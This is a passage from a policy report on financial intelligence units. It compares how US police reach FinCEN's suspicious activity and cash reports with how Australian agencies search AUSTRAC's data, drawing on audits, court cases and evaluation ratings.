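The crude figures don't support the idea that a buffer makes banks more willing to report. If it did, one would expect administrative units to receive more reports than police units, other things being equal. But in 2003 Britain's police unit received roughly 170 reports per 100,000 inhabitants, while Slovenia's administrative unit received about four. Malta's unit is also outside the police, and Europol complained that the country generated too few reports.

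However, countries also differ in other ways that affect how many reports banks file. British banks have strong legal reasons to file, whoever reads the reports. Countries also define reports differently; the Netherlands, for example, collects reports of "unusual" transactions, a wider category than suspicious ones. *Do More Suspicious Transaction Reports Lead to More Convictions for Money Laundering?* (Jensen, Hansen and Rose, 2025) found that annual reports per 100,000 inhabitants in EU countries between 2006 and 2014 ranged from fewer than four to more than 2,300. Any effect of the unit's location would be hard to find among differences of that size.

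Banks may also file few reports for reasons other than fear of the police. In *Suspicious Activity Reporting Varies Significantly Across Europe*, an article from ACAMS, an association of anti-laundering specialists, an interviewee said that Swiss firms may file few reports but sometimes drop customers they suspect.

A comparison of two administrative units is more informative. Jensen and colleagues describe work by Unger and van Waarden on the United States and the Netherlands after both adopted a "risk-based" approach, which leaves banks more room for judgment. In the United States, reports rose and laundering convictions fell, while the opposite happened in the Netherlands. Unger and van Waarden attribute the difference to the adversarial legal tradition in the United States and the cooperative one in the Netherlands. If they are right, how regulators treat banks matters more than which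 model the FIU follows.

Report volumes therefore neither confirm nor refute the claim that a buffer encourages reporting. Banks reportedly prefer administrative units, which suggests they are more comfortable with them but doesn't show that they report differently. A better test would track reporting before and after a country moved its unit out of the police, as Germany did, but only if the reporting rules and penalties stayed the same.

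More reports are also of doubtful value. Jensen and colleagues compared the number of reports in 28 EU countries with convictions for money laundering in the following years. They found no statistically significant relationship once they allowed for lasting differences between countries and a common trend over time. Without those adjustments, countries with more reports had more convictions, though each extra report added less than the one before. Laundering convictions are a narrow measure, because they leave out reports that help to catch a thief or a tax evader. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a rise in reports as a success.

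### What the international ratings measure

The report counts in that study came from Europol, the EU's police agency. Europol's own 2017 study is the source of the often-quoted figure that only about one report in ten led to further investigation, a share that had not changed since 2006. The figure is now mainly of historical interest. It also does not measure precision, because it depends on the number of available investigators as well as the quality of the reports, and the countries included counted different things as reports.

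The FATF and its regional partner bodies offer a broader measure. Their evaluators visit each country and grade how well its authorities use financial intelligence, on a scale of low, moderate, substantial and high. In 2022 the FATF reported that 28 per cent of 120 jurisdictions had earned one of the top two grades. The share was 58 per cent among its own members and 18 per cent among members of the regional bodies. Yet 91 per cent of the jurisdictions met all or most of the legal requirements for an FIU. Only 9 per cent earned a top-two grade for investigating and prosecuting laundering, so good intelligence often did not lead to effective investigations or prosecutions. According to its *Consolidated assessment ratings*, the FATF uses a new evaluation method for reports published from 2025, so comparisons between the newer grades and these require caution.

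The Egmont Group's *Enhancing the effectiveness of the AML/CFT mechanism through a horizontal analysis* (2025) examines 23 European and neighbouring jurisdictions. For the use of financial intelligence, only Israel had a high grade, five jurisdictions had a substantial grade, 15, including the United Kingdom, had a moderate one, and Gibraltar and the Isle of Man had a low one. Twelve of the 23 complied fully with the FATF's recommendation on FIUs. Four of those twelve reached the top two grades, compared with two of the other eleven. Gibraltar had the lowest grade for results despite full marks for its legal framework.

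The Egmont Group's analysts also sorted the evaluators' findings into common themes. Where grades were low, reporting entities filed defensively, the FIU and the police were short of staff and technology, and the police did not use the unit's disclosures to decide which cases to pursue. In the better-rated jurisdictions, investigators used the disclosures regularly. The group warns against reading too much into the pattern because so few jurisdictions fall outside the moderate grade. Some of the evaluations were also old, the earliest from 2015.

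These grades describe the whole chain from bank to court, so a unit that filters very well can earn a poor grade if the police ignore what it sends them. The grades also depend heavily on judgment. Jensen and colleagues cite earlier criticism by Levi and others that such evaluations rest mostly on narrative and offer little evidence of effectiveness. Evaluators typically look at successful cases, the number and quality of incoming reports, the unit's computer systems and the feedback it gives to banks. A unit could do well on all of these and still have thousands of unread reports about crimes in its database.

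## What do American police see of the reports filed with FinCEN?

American police can search the whole database of the country's FIU, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), so an analyst's mistake cannot keep a report of crime from them. FinCEN is part of the Treasury and separate from the police, which is why the IMF and World Bank counted it as an administrative unit. But the law requires it to run a data access service for the whole government, and investigators from hundreds of agencies can read what a bank wrote about a customer without going through a FinCEN analyst.

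### From the bank to the database

The main American reporting law, the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, requires banks to keep records and report to the government. A bank files a SAR about suspicious activity involving more than $5,000. It files a currency transaction report, the American threshold report for cash, when a customer's cash transactions exceed $10,000 in a day. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025*, some 335,000 banks and other filers send it reports, including 4.8 million SARs and 21.5 million cash reports in the twelve months to September 2025.

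All reports filed with FinCEN go into one database, which police can search. Suppose the florist in the earlier example banked in Ohio. The $9,000 deposits would not trigger a cash report, but the bank would file a SAR because deliberately splitting deposits to stay under the threshold is itself a crime, called structuring. A detective looking into the car dealer could then type the shared telephone number into FinCEN's search tool and find the SARs on both businesses. The tool also accepts names, parts of addresses and keywords. According to the House Judiciary Committee staff report *Financial Surveillance in the United States* (December 2024), FinCEN's deputy director, Jimmy Kirby, told congressional investigators that a search for his own name would bring up every SAR, cash report and other form that anyone had filed about him.

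Checking the bank's suspicion about the florist against tax records and the company register would be the detective's job, not an FIU analyst's.

### Direct access and bulk access

An agency that wants direct access writes to FinCEN to explain why it needs the data. If FinCEN agrees, the two sign an agreement that limits what users may search for and, in its newer versions, allows FinCEN to inspect the agency. The agency appoints a coordinator, who adds users and should remove them when they leave or no longer need the data. Users take a training course every two years and accept the conditions of use every year. FinCEN logs their searches, and its system suspends accounts that have been idle for 90 days. A police force without direct access can ask FinCEN, or a coordinator in its own state, to run a search for it.

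In fiscal 2025, 464 agencies had direct access to the reports. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 327 law-enforcement agencies with direct access in mid-2023, about half of them federal (*Currency Transaction Reports*, 2024). The agencies outside law enforcement are mostly financial regulators and intelligence agencies.

A few federal agencies also have bulk access, which FinCEN now calls Agency Integrated Access. Most of them download an encrypted file from FinCEN and load it into their own systems, where they can combine it with other records and run analyses that FinCEN's search tool does not support. An agency must first show that the search tool cannot meet its needs. Nine agencies had agreements for bulk access in March 2023. According to the House Judiciary Committee's staff, they included the FBI, the tax authority (the IRS),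 the Secret Service, the immigration police, the National Security Agency, the National Counterterrorism Center and one agency whose participation is classified.

| | Direct access | Bulk access |
|---|---|---|
| Where users search | FinCEN's search tool | The agency's own systems |
| Who approves users | The agency's coordinator, with FinCEN | The agency |
| Who keeps the log of searches | FinCEN | The agency |
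| Agencies | 464 (fiscal 2025) | 9 (March 2023) |
| Users | 14,415 (2023) | About 27,000 (September 2023) |
| Searches in fiscal 2025 | 2.52 million | 61.38 million |

The two groups of users add up to about 41,000 people, though some of them probably have both kinds of access. FinCEN told the committee that it has no exact current count of bulk users, because the agencies manage those accounts. Published figures for direct users differ. FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2023* (2024) gave "over 25,000" people with access to the data. The committee's summary presents this as the number using the search tool, but the body of its report gives the lower figure in the table. FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024* (2025) put authorised personnel at just over 12,000.

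### 63.9 million searches and 540 analytical reports

FinCEN analyses reports as well as storing them. In fiscal 2025 it gave about 540 analytical reports to police and other users, up from nearly 400 the year before. Outside agencies searched the data about 63.9 million times that year, and bulk users made 96 per cent of those searches. American investigators therefore get most of what they learn from SARs by searching for it themselves, usually on systems that FinCEN does not run.

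The ratio is much weaker evidence of the value of FinCEN's analysts, because one analytical report may draw on thousands of SARs, while a search may return none. For example, FinCEN's September 2026 study of investment scams covered 33,904 reports and about $12.7 billion in suspicious activity, according to *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Morrison Foerster. Such a study can show how the scams relate to one another, which thousands of separate name searches cannot.

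The search counts also don't measure how many SARs anyone read. The searches cover every type of report and many years of filings, and cash reports far outnumber SARs. Software may also run some searches automatically. Based on the user counts above, bulk users average roughly 2,300 searches a year each, and direct users about 200. Some agencies' software may check FinCEN's data whenever an agent opens a file, which would easily explain the gap, but FinCEN does not publish a breakdown. FinCEN's totals are inconsistent even for its own tool. It reported 2.3 million searches for fiscal 2023 but told the House committee that users had run 3.36 million in 2023. The difference between a fiscal and a calendar year might explain part of that gap, but is unlikely to account for a million searches.

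### Who reads the new reports

Investigators can find a SAR through a search only if they already have a name, a number or a keyword to look for. If nobody is investigating the florist, nobody will search for the florist's name, and the SAR could stay unread even though thousands of police can search the database.

SAR review teams are meant to deal with this problem. In these teams, investigators from several agencies meet regularly to review the reports, choose which are worth pursuing and assign each lead to a suitable agency. IRS criminal investigators lead or take part in teams in 94 federal judicial districts, according to the IRS (2026). The teams seized assets worth $385.4 million from fiscal 2023 to 2025.

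These teams do much of the filtering that an FIU would do in a closed system, but they do it on the police side. Filtering in the United States therefore doesn't limit access, because investigators sort the reports to save their own time and can still see the ones they set aside. It is hard to say how well they sort, since the IRS does not report how many SARs the teams read or how many leads came to nothing. If the 4.8 million SARs were spread evenly, each of the 94 districts would receive about 200 every working day, so a team that meets occasionally must choose most of its reading by keyword, amount or type of crime. It can miss reports for the same reasons as an FIU, although a detective who later comes across the suspect can still find those reports.

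### What the auditors found

Because FinCEN does not act as a buffer between the police and the reports, customers' protection depends heavily on agreements, accounts and logs. The Treasury's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (OIG), has been auditing these controls since 2019.

Treasury OIG's *Audit of FinCEN's Management of BSA Data* (2024) examined 104 of the 12,614 accounts for the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) database that were active on 29 May 2019. Every user's agency had signed an agreement, and 91 users had completed the training and accepted the conditions. The other 13 had not searched the database in the two years under review and were not yet required to do either.

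But 49 of the 104 profiles did not confirm that the user had passed a background check, which the agreements require. FinCEN's software let coordinators leave the box empty. The auditors did not establish how many of the 49 users lacked a check, and FinCEN could not. Agencies also rarely told FinCEN when they withdrew someone's access. FinCEN had no records of such notices even for serious cases, such as an employee who had made improper searches, so it might never learn of misuse. Of 43 accounts belonging to people who had left FinCEN itself, technicians closed six late, one of them 24 days after the employee's departure.

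Treasury OIG's *Audit of FinCEN's Management of BSA Data* (February 2026) covers bulk access and the written agreements. In 2019, 11 agencies held bulk copies of the data and had given about 35,000 users access to them. FinCEN had been signing bulk agreements since 2005 but had no record of why it decided to offer bulk data or how it reviewed each agency's request. Its policy required it to reconsider each agency's need at least every five years. It sent questionnaires in 2019, but the auditors found no sign that anyone had used the answers.

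The paperwork was poor in other ways. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a bank regulator, had a bulk copy for more than ten years without a written agreement, until FinCEN cut off its access in 2022. Another 11 agencies sent staff to search the database on computers at FinCEN's offices, also without agreements. Two of FinCEN's lists showed 13 and 14 agencies with bulk access, when the true number was 11. FinCEN's files were missing the agency's original request for seven of the eight bulk agreements the auditors tested.

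The most serious finding for the public is that FinCEN's privacy notice did not clearly mention bulk copies. FinCEN must explain in this notice how it uses records about individuals, and it last updated the notice in 2014. Its officials argued that two broad clauses about sharing information covered bulk copies. The auditors disagreed, partly because some of the data in a bulk copy would be irrelevant to the agency receiving it. FinCEN also promised in the notice that its staff would review each record whenever someone retrieved it, but they did not, and could not have with tens of millions of searches a year.

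Both audits rely on old evidence. The account data date from 2016 to early 2020 and the lists of agreements from 2019, although fieldwork continued until March 2023 for the first audit and April 2024 for the second. The auditors did not choose their samples at random, so the 49 in 104 is not an estimate for all users. FinCEN accepted every recommendation. By February 2026 it said it had renewed more than 70 per cent of its agreements, ended the searches at its offices and begun assessing each new bulk agreement individually. OIG had not verified these changes, and it still wanted an assessment of whether to offer bulk access at all.

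The auditors did not examine who could use the data inside the bulk agencies, because FinCEN held no list of those users. They also left FinCEN's monitoring of searches to a fourth audit. The two audits therefore test whether FinCEN knew who had access to the data, but provide little evidence on whether users had good reasons for their searches. A log of searches can help catch someone who looks up a neighbour, but only if somebody reads it. It could not prevent the leak of SARs known as the FinCEN Files.

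### The case for letting police search

The best argument for open access is that a SAR often becomes useful only when someone it names comes up in another case. The clearest figures come from the IRS's criminal investigators, who in fiscal 2025 checked 94 per cent of their cases against FinCEN's data and ran more than 3.9 million searches. Of the investigations they opened, 88.6 per cent had a main subject who appeared in at least one report filed with FinCEN, but only 11.7 per cent began with a report. SARs prompted about nine in ten of those, or roughly one in ten of all investigations opened.

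Figures from the head of the IRS's investigators suggest that they use the data mainly to look up people they already suspect, although he calls it "often the first signal that something isn't right". Nearly nine in ten cases start elsewhere, for instance with a tax return or an informant. An FIU analyst deciding today which SARs to forward cannot know whose name will come up in three years. A closed unit could answer requests about named suspects, but the IRS alone runs more than 15,000 searches per working day. Handling each by hand would require far more staff, or the unit would have to refuse most of them.

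The figures still overstate how much the reports help. In two-thirds of the IRS's new investigations, the main subject appeared in a cash report, but many honest shopkeepers appear in them too. Cash reports named nearly 11 million business customers in fiscal 2023, so finding a suspect in the database does not mean that the report advanced the case. The IRS also cites a 98 per cent conviction rate for cases with reports, but it does not give the rate for cases without them, and prosecutors tend to take on cases they expect to win.

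The FBI's figures have the same weakness. FinCEN's review links reports to 5,957 people arrested by the FBI in fiscal 2025 and to 2,795 people convicted. Reports were connected to 47.6 per cent of the FBI's active investigations into organised drug crime, 38.8 per cent of those into complex financial crime and 15.1 per cent of those into international terrorism. With shares this large, the reports very likely contributed something, but a "link" may be anything from the tip that exposed a fraud to a report of a routine cash deposit.

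Investigators value the reports. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) found that more than 72 per cent of surveyed staff at six federal law-enforcement agencies had used them between 2015 and 2018. Staff most often found the reports useful for identifying new subjects or expanding an existing case. Agencies with direct access searched the database for about 133,000 cases in 2018, up 31 per cent in four years.

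GAO also found that relatively few local police forces without direct access had asked anyone to search the reports on their behalf in 2018, although many investigate financial crime. Some may not have known that the reports existed. GAO concluded that such agencies might be missing useful evidence and urged FinCEN to promote wider use. In 2025 FinCEN responded by changing how it inspects the state coordinators, who now help it identify agencies that search often enough to justify direct access. The low number of requests in 2018 is some evidence that even a modest obstacle, such as having to ask another office, can discourage police from using the reports, but it doesn't show how many crimes the reports would have helped them solve.

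### *United States v. Miller* and the argument over warrants

American police generally need no warrant or subpoena to search FinCEN's database. The legal basis is *United States v. Miller*, a 1976 Supreme Court case. Federal agents suspected Mitch Miller of making untaxed whiskey and used subpoenas to get copies of his cheques and deposit slips from two banks. Miller argued that the subpoenas were defective and that the agents had violated the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches. The Court held that he had no protected interest in the papers because they were the banks' business records and he had voluntarily revealed their contents to the banks, taking the risk that the banks would pass them on. Lawyers call this reasoning the third-party doctrine.

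Congress partly disagreed, and passed the Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978. The Act requires federal agencies to use a subpoena or another formal procedure to get a customer's bank records, and usually to notify the customer, but it exempts reports that banks must file by law. A federal agent therefore needs a subpoena or similar to get the florist's bank statements, but not to read a SAR that summarises them.

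Critics of *Miller* doubt that customers give banks their information voluntarily. Justice William Brennan argued in dissent that nobody can take part in modern economic life without a bank account. The House committee's staff make the same point about cards and payment apps, which let banks see far more of people's lives than they could in 1976. They also quote Justice William Douglas, who wrote in his dissent from the 1974 decision upholding the Bank Secrecy Act that bank records reveal a person's "religion, ideology, opinions, and interests".

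A second objection is that the agents in *Miller* sought the records of someone they already suspected, while FinCEN's database covers millions of people whom no police officer suspected when the bank filed. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required a warrant for extended mobile phone location records, even though the phone company holds them, because they reveal so much about a person's movements. Critics see extending that protection to bank data as a natural next step. The Court, however, expressly left *Miller* in place, so warrantless searches of the database remain lawful unless it changes its mind. Defenders can also point out that a SAR, unlike a phone company's location log, exists because someone at the bank thought the activity looked suspicious.

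That defence is weaker if the suspicion came from the police. The House committee staff's December 2024 report accuses the FBI of giving banks names and criteria and encouraging them to file SARs on matching customers. The FBI could then read those SARs in the database without legal process. The committee's first staff report, *Financial Surveillance in the United States* (House Judiciary Committee, March 2024), covered what federal agencies sent to banks after the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. One document suggested filtering payments for words such as "TRUMP" and "MAGA", according to the committee's later letter to the FBI (House Judiciary Committee, 2025). The staff say that after the attack the FBI and FinCEN encouraged banks to file SARs on hundreds of people with no clear link to crime. At least one bank asked the FBI for legal process before it would hand over information.

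The staff of a Republican-led committee investigating what its members call the "weaponization" of government wrote these reports, and they present the evidence to make a case. The FBI was also looking for participants in a real attack. But some Democrats share the underlying worry. *Wyden, Davidson, Jayapal and Biggs Call for GAO Investigation*, from the Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, reports that two Democrats, Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Jayapal, joined two Republicans in asking GAO to investigate warrantless access to bank records, including through SARs.

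The episode matters for the design of a buffer because it illustrates how police can suggest a suspicion to a bank, then read the bank's report as though the suspicion were the bank's own. A closed FIU, which keeps police out of its database, could prevent this by refusing to forward SARs that merely repeat a police request. But closing the database does little good if the FIU does what police ask, and by the committee's account FinCEN helped to make the requests.

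Critics also say that most SARs concern innocent people. Anthony (2026), in testimony to Congress, noted that only 0.013 per cent of SARs concern terrorism and 0.04 per cent human trafficking. This is a fair answer to politicians who justify the whole system by those crimes, but it does not show that the people named in the other reports are innocent. In fiscal 2023 banks marked about 1.75 million SARs as possible fraud and 1.63 million as possible money laundering, and some carried both labels. These labels record only what the bank suspected, so they do not show what share of the people reported were innocent.

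### How many reports the police open

Police opened only about 5.4 per cent of the cash reports filed between fiscal 2014 and fiscal 2023, according to GAO's analysis of FinCEN's records of more than 167 million reports. Even for reports filed in 2014, which police had the most time to open, the share had reached only 7.6 per cent by 2023.

The 5.4 per cent covers only FinCEN's own tool, but agents do much of their searching on bulk copies of the reports. GAO combined the tool's records for fiscal 2023 with those of several agencies' systems and found that police had opened less than 3 per cent of the ten years' reports that year. These counts are inexact. The IRS's system records a cash report as opened when an agent loads a page on which it appears, even if the agent doesn't look at it. FinCEN's tool shows some details in its list of results, and it does not record a report as opened if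 an agent reads only those.

The process can be mechanical. In fiscal 2023, police opened 52 per cent of the cash reports that named more than 50 people or businesses, compared with 2.3 per cent of all cash reports. GAO suspects that police open these reports more often because they contain more names for a search to match, and some officials complained that they produce many false matches.

These figures do not cover SARs, which GAO did not count in the same way. Police probably open a much larger share of SARs than of cash reports. From 2019 to 2022, they opened SARs about structuring more than 450,000 times a year through FinCEN's tool, while banks reported more than 900,000 instances of structuring each year. The two figures are not directly comparable, because one SAR can be opened many times, but no plausible correction would bring the share of SARs opened down to the rate for cash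 reports.

Critics take the low rate as evidence that the government collects tens of millions of records it never uses. Supporters can reply that nobody knows in advance which records an investigation will need, and that an unread report intrudes less on the customer than one that police read. GAO's survey supports the critics on cash reports. In it, 91 per cent of law-enforcement agencies called these reports important to their cases, but about 90 per cent said they could have used SARs instead, and 64 per cent said they could have done so about as efficiently. If the Treasury had raised the $10,000 threshold with inflation since 1972, the threshold would have reached about $72,880 by 2023, and banks would have filed at least 90 per cent fewer cash reports in each year since 2014.

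Better data on results might settle the argument, but agencies rarely collect them. In 2021 Congress told the Justice Department to report each year on how often the reports contributed to arrests and convictions. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that none of the agencies the department contacted for its first report supplied the required statistics. The department has since improved its methods, but its second report still had no figures on outcomes for cash reports. In GAO's later survey, only 13 per cent of agencies said they tracked their use of cash reports.

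Investigators use the reports to find other evidence, and officials at four agencies told GAO that they do not mention cash reports in court records or warrants. This is part of why the reports' contribution is hard to trace. It also means that a defendant may never learn of the reports and so be unable to challenge their use.

FinCEN relies instead on user satisfaction surveys. In its 2025 survey, 91 per cent of about 1,400 respondents found the data valuable for detecting and deterring crime. FinCEN warns that the low response rate may limit the usefulness of the results, and GAO had judged FinCEN's earlier surveys unreliable. Respondents also chose both to search the database and to answer the survey, so they are likely to think well of the data.

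### Rule changes in 2026

The main regulatory changes in 2026 concern what banks and companies must report, and leave police access to the database unchanged. In April, FinCEN and three banking regulators proposed that banks focus on riskier customers, and the Federal Reserve followed in July. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, the Federal Reserve's version would have supervisors act on "significant or systemic" failures rather than isolated ones. In Takáts's model, a lower risk of punishment for one missed transaction should mean fewer needless SARs. But regulators still impose heavy fines for serious failures. In August, FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services $125 million, its largest penalty against a broker-dealer.

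In September the regulators reminded banks that they may ask customers about odd transactions, and may tell them that an account was blocked or closed because of suspected fraud. Banks must still not reveal that a suspicious activity report (SAR) exists. The statement did not change any rules, but a bank that feels free to ask a customer where cash came from may find that it has nothing to report.

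FinCEN narrowed some demands for data and kept others. In August it permanently exempted American companies from having to tell it who owns them, so investigators have one less source for checking who is behind a shell company. In November it withdrew a 2020 plan to collect identifying details on much smaller cross-border payments, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*. However, money transfer shops and similar businesses along parts of the Mexican border must report cash transactions of $1,000 or more until March 2027, and investigators with access to the database can search those reports too.

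## What do Australian agencies see of the reports filed with AUSTRAC?

Australian police can search their FIU's raw reports much as American police can, but the Australian database includes far more reports of ordinary payments. The Australian Transaction Reports and Analysis Centre (AUSTRAC), which dates from 1989, receives a report of every international transfer instruction, regardless of amount or suspicion. AUSTRAC's *Agency brief 2025* (2025), written for the responsible minister, puts its holdings at about 2 billion records. Partner agencies can search these records directly and can see a new SAR within 24 hours of AUSTRAC receiving it.

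### A regulator that also reads the reports

For the year to June 2025, AUSTRAC (2025) counted 232.2 million transfer reports, 2.0 million reports of large cash transactions and 452,951 SARs (called suspicious matter reports in Australia). Only about one in 520 of these reports arose from a suspicion.

In Australia, each of the florist's deposits of 9,000 would also have fallen below the cash threshold. But the bank would have had to report that the florist had wired money to the trading company, even if no clerk was suspicious. A detective looking into the trading company could find the florist from that report alone, whereas an American detective would depend on the bank having filed a SAR.

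AUSTRAC also supervises the 19,374 businesses that report to it. It calls this double role rare, though FinCEN also fines banks, and says others see it as international best practice. Each half of the agency can use what the other learns. For example, when its intelligence showed that criminals were using cryptocurrency cash machines, its regulators limited cash deposits and withdrawals to A$5,000 and refused to renew one operator's registration. AUSTRAC also referred more than 100 likely scam victims or perpetrators to law enforcement.

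The drawback is that AUSTRAC, which receives the banks' reports, can also punish them for reporting too little. Its court cases have cost the bank Westpac A$1.3 billion and the casino company Crown A$450 million. In Takáts's model, penalties on that scale lead banks to report whenever they have the slightest doubt. SARs have increased about tenfold since around 2010, as the model would predict, but more online fraud and better monitoring software could also have caused the increase.

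On the other hand, an agency that has to process poor reports has a motive to ask for fewer of them. According to AUSTRAC's February 2026 briefing *Cost to small business*, the agency's chief executive has offered to help cut the number of SARs that "contribute little to overall intelligence outcomes".

### Who may search and whom they may tell

Australian law keeps AUSTRAC's data secret, with large exceptions. AUSTRAC's *Future Law Compilation of the Anti-Money Laundering and Counter-Terrorism Financing Act 2006* (2024) sets out the rules as parliament amended them in 2024. AUSTRAC's staff face up to two years in prison for using or revealing its information without permission. But the chief executive may authorise officials of federal, state and territory agencies to search specified information "for the purposes of performing the agency's functions". These searches don't require a court's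 approval or any connection to money laundering. A state agency must first promise in writing to follow the federal privacy principles, and every partner agency signs a memorandum of understanding with AUSTRAC on security and handling.

Officials who search the database may pass what they find to officials of other agencies for use in their duties, including agencies that cannot search it themselves. More people can therefore learn what a bank wrote than have accounts. Canada, by contrast, does not give police access to its FIU's database.

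The courts see much less, because officials may disclose a transfer or cash report for use in a court case, but not a SAR. SARs are also inadmissible as evidence except in a few proceedings, such as prosecutions for misusing the data.

The reform act of 2024, published on the Federal Register of Legislation (2024), left these domestic rules largely alone but made it easier to change which agencies may send AUSTRAC's information abroad. The list of those agencies used to be in the act and is now in separate rules. AUSTRAC's chief executive makes those rules, as AUSTRAC's *Explanatory Statement* (2025) notes, so the list can grow without a new act of parliament. An agency on the list must still get the foreign government to promise to protect the information and use it only for the agreed purpose. When AUSTRAC itself sends information abroad, its chief executive decides whether to ask for such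 a promise.

The act also gave AUSTRAC the power to order anyone, not only a reporting entity, to hand over information that may help its work against serious crime, usually with at least 14 days' notice. AUSTRAC can now also authorise people to volunteer information that a duty of confidence would otherwise stop them from sharing.

Under the act, a senior police officer can also send a bank a "keep open notice" directly, if the officer believes that continuing to serve a customer would help to investigate a serious offence. The bank may still close the account, but if it doesn't, it can skip customer checks that might alert the suspect. The notice lasts up to six months, and police can extend it. AUSTRAC receives a copy and can revoke a notice that breaks the rules.

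Under a note in the act, receiving such a notice does not in itself oblige the bank to file a SAR. This gives some protection against the practice alleged by staff of the US House Judiciary Committee, in which police suggested suspicions to banks and then read them in the banks' reports. The protection is only partial because a bank that hears from the police may well look harder at the customer and find its own reasons to report.

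### How much agencies search

On 30 June 2025, AUSTRAC's search system had 4,801 active users at 42 partner agencies, or about 175 per million inhabitants, compared with roughly 120 in the United States. Thirteen years earlier, 3,266 people at 39 agencies had access, according to a 2013 audit by the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO). AUSTRAC's figure for June 2024 was higher, at 5,331, but it counted everyone with access and may have included people who never used the system.

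Users ran 10.3 million searches in 2024–25, about as many as the year before. Each user ran about 2,100 on average, roughly ten times as many as Americans who use FinCEN's own search tool. But AUSTRAC counts another search each time a user filters a list of results, so the real difference is probably smaller.

The three heaviest users were the Australian Federal Police, the tax office and the Department of Home Affairs, whose work includes immigration. Agencies have long used the database for work that has little to do with organised crime. In 2011–12 the welfare agency Centrelink used AUSTRAC's intelligence in 973 cases and reported savings of A$3.1 million, or about A$3,200 a case. The law permits this because it lets each agency search for the purposes of its own functions, but a bank customer might not expect an agency to check benefit claims with a system meant to combat money laundering.

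### What the auditors found in 2013

ANAO examined how AUSTRAC assessed reports and supplied intelligence to its partners. It reviewed agreements with seven important partner agencies and ten foreign counterparts, studied how analysts managed six kinds of assessment, and asked the seven agencies for their views. This could show whether AUSTRAC's procedures were sound, but not whether its analysts had picked the right reports.

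From 2008–09, AUSTRAC received an average of 43,191 SARs a year and disseminated 54,113. The most likely explanation is that AUSTRAC counted a report once for every agency it went to. AUSTRAC would have forwarded about half of the reports it received if each forwarded report went to an average of 2.5 agencies, and all of them if the average was 1.25. The two totals therefore aren't enough to calculate the share forwarded, and comparing them with the totals of a unit that counts each report once would be meaningless.

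The analysts could not keep up with reports of all types, which had risen from 18 million in 2007–08 to more than 59 million in 2011–12, mostly because of international transfers. Backlogs developed for SARs and for alerts from AUSTRAC's automated monitoring system, and AUSTRAC missed its processing targets for both in 2011–12. It lacked the capacity to assess every report that its own rules had marked as relevant to a key risk. Managers received inconsistent information about the queues and no documented reasons for the missed targets.

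As in the United States, detectives could still search the waiting reports by name, so the backlog mattered most for people nobody was investigating yet.

ANAO also found weak checks on the people who searched AUSTRAC's data. Partner agencies had caught some of their own employees using the data improperly. AUSTRAC had the right to inspect partners' logs of the information they passed on to other agencies, and to ask for an audit of their officials' online access, but it had never done either. It relied on letters in which the agencies confirmed that they were following the rules, so the only known cases of misuse were those the agencies had found themselves.

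AUSTRAC learned little about whether its work was useful. In 2011–12 domestic partners returned 242 receipts and feedback forms for 1,513 disseminations (16 per cent). Some officials at both AUSTRAC and its partners told the auditors that they saw little value in the forms. AUSTRAC also expected quarterly feedback reports from each of its 39 partners, or 156 for the year, and received eight. When the auditors asked the seven agencies directly, the answers were overwhelmingly positive, but only three had tried to measure what the intelligence contributed to their work.

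### What has changed since the audit

Feedback to AUSTRAC has improved but is still patchy. In 2024–25 it received specific comments on 151 of its 507 analytical reports, or 30 per cent. That figure isn't strictly comparable with the earlier one, which included simple receipts.

AUSTRAC now also tracks the results of some of its work. It made 177 referrals to four task forces in 2024–25, and 115 had led to an "outcome" by the end of June. The rate ranged from 81 per cent at the money-laundering task force to 25 per cent at the one on terrorist and other threat financing. These figures are closer to a measure of precision than the old forms were, but an outcome may be only a new line of inquiry. The count also covers only people whom AUSTRAC chose to refer, so it doesn't measure how many people it missed.

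The evidence on the raw data is much weaker. AUSTRAC reports that 98 per cent of the users who answered a survey thought the data had at least "somewhat of an impact" on their work, but fewer than 70 of the 4,801 users answered it.

In 2025, AUSTRAC was preparing for oversight by the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, the watchdog for Australia's intelligence agencies. The Inspector-General could examine how AUSTRAC's own analysts use the data, but catching a state police officer who looks up a neighbour depends on AUSTRAC or the officer's own force checking searches.

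### What analysts add when partners have the raw data

AUSTRAC's analysts completed 847 reports in 2011–12 and 507 in 2024–25, although AUSTRAC may have changed what it counts. Over the same period, the number of SARs it received each year grew tenfold and its database grew about eightfold. Outside agencies therefore rely more on their own searches, as agencies do in the United States.

Analysts can still point out suspects and patterns that nobody has thought to search for. In 2024–25 AUSTRAC sent out 228 reports that identified a theme, threat or insight new to its partners, who confirmed that 115 of the reports had led to an outcome. One report described new methods used by human traffickers and led to arrests. Another identified Australian accounts used to buy computer-generated images of child sexual abuse.

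Analysts can also combine AUSTRAC's records with information that partners lack. Since 2017 AUSTRAC has run the Fintel Alliance, in which 30 members, including banks, police and security agencies, work side by side. In late 2024 the alliance began pooling members' data on a shared platform, starting with cash laundering. The alliance found a suspicious network and referred it to the police.

The alliance puts bankers and police in the same room, which makes it nearly the opposite of a buffer. Australia's big banks have joined anyway, but their membership is only weak evidence that some banks do not mind working closely with police, because banks facing billion-dollar penalties have reason to look cooperative.

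### The case for fast access

AUSTRAC describes its search system as a way to give partners analysis in near real time. Speed can matter because criminals can now move money almost instantly, and cryptocurrency transfers are irreversible. The agencies that ANAO consulted particularly valued quick updates on national security matters. With direct access, agencies don't have to wait for an analyst, but they still have to wait for the bank to file the SAR, because the 24 hours start only when AUSTRAC receives it.

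The best-documented benefits are at the tax office, where speed matters least. In 2023–24, a tax-led task force used AUSTRAC's data in 1,893 cases that contributed to the recovery of A$292 million. The covering letter of AUSTRAC's brief also attributes A$697 million in tax bills to its information, but the brief itself describes that sum as the task force's total, to which AUSTRAC contributed. Tax investigators often work on income earned months or years before. They need a long and complete record of transfers, and a unit that took a week or two to answer requests could still supply most of it. Speed matters more in counter-terrorism and at the border, where agencies publish little about results.

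### The businesses added in July 2026

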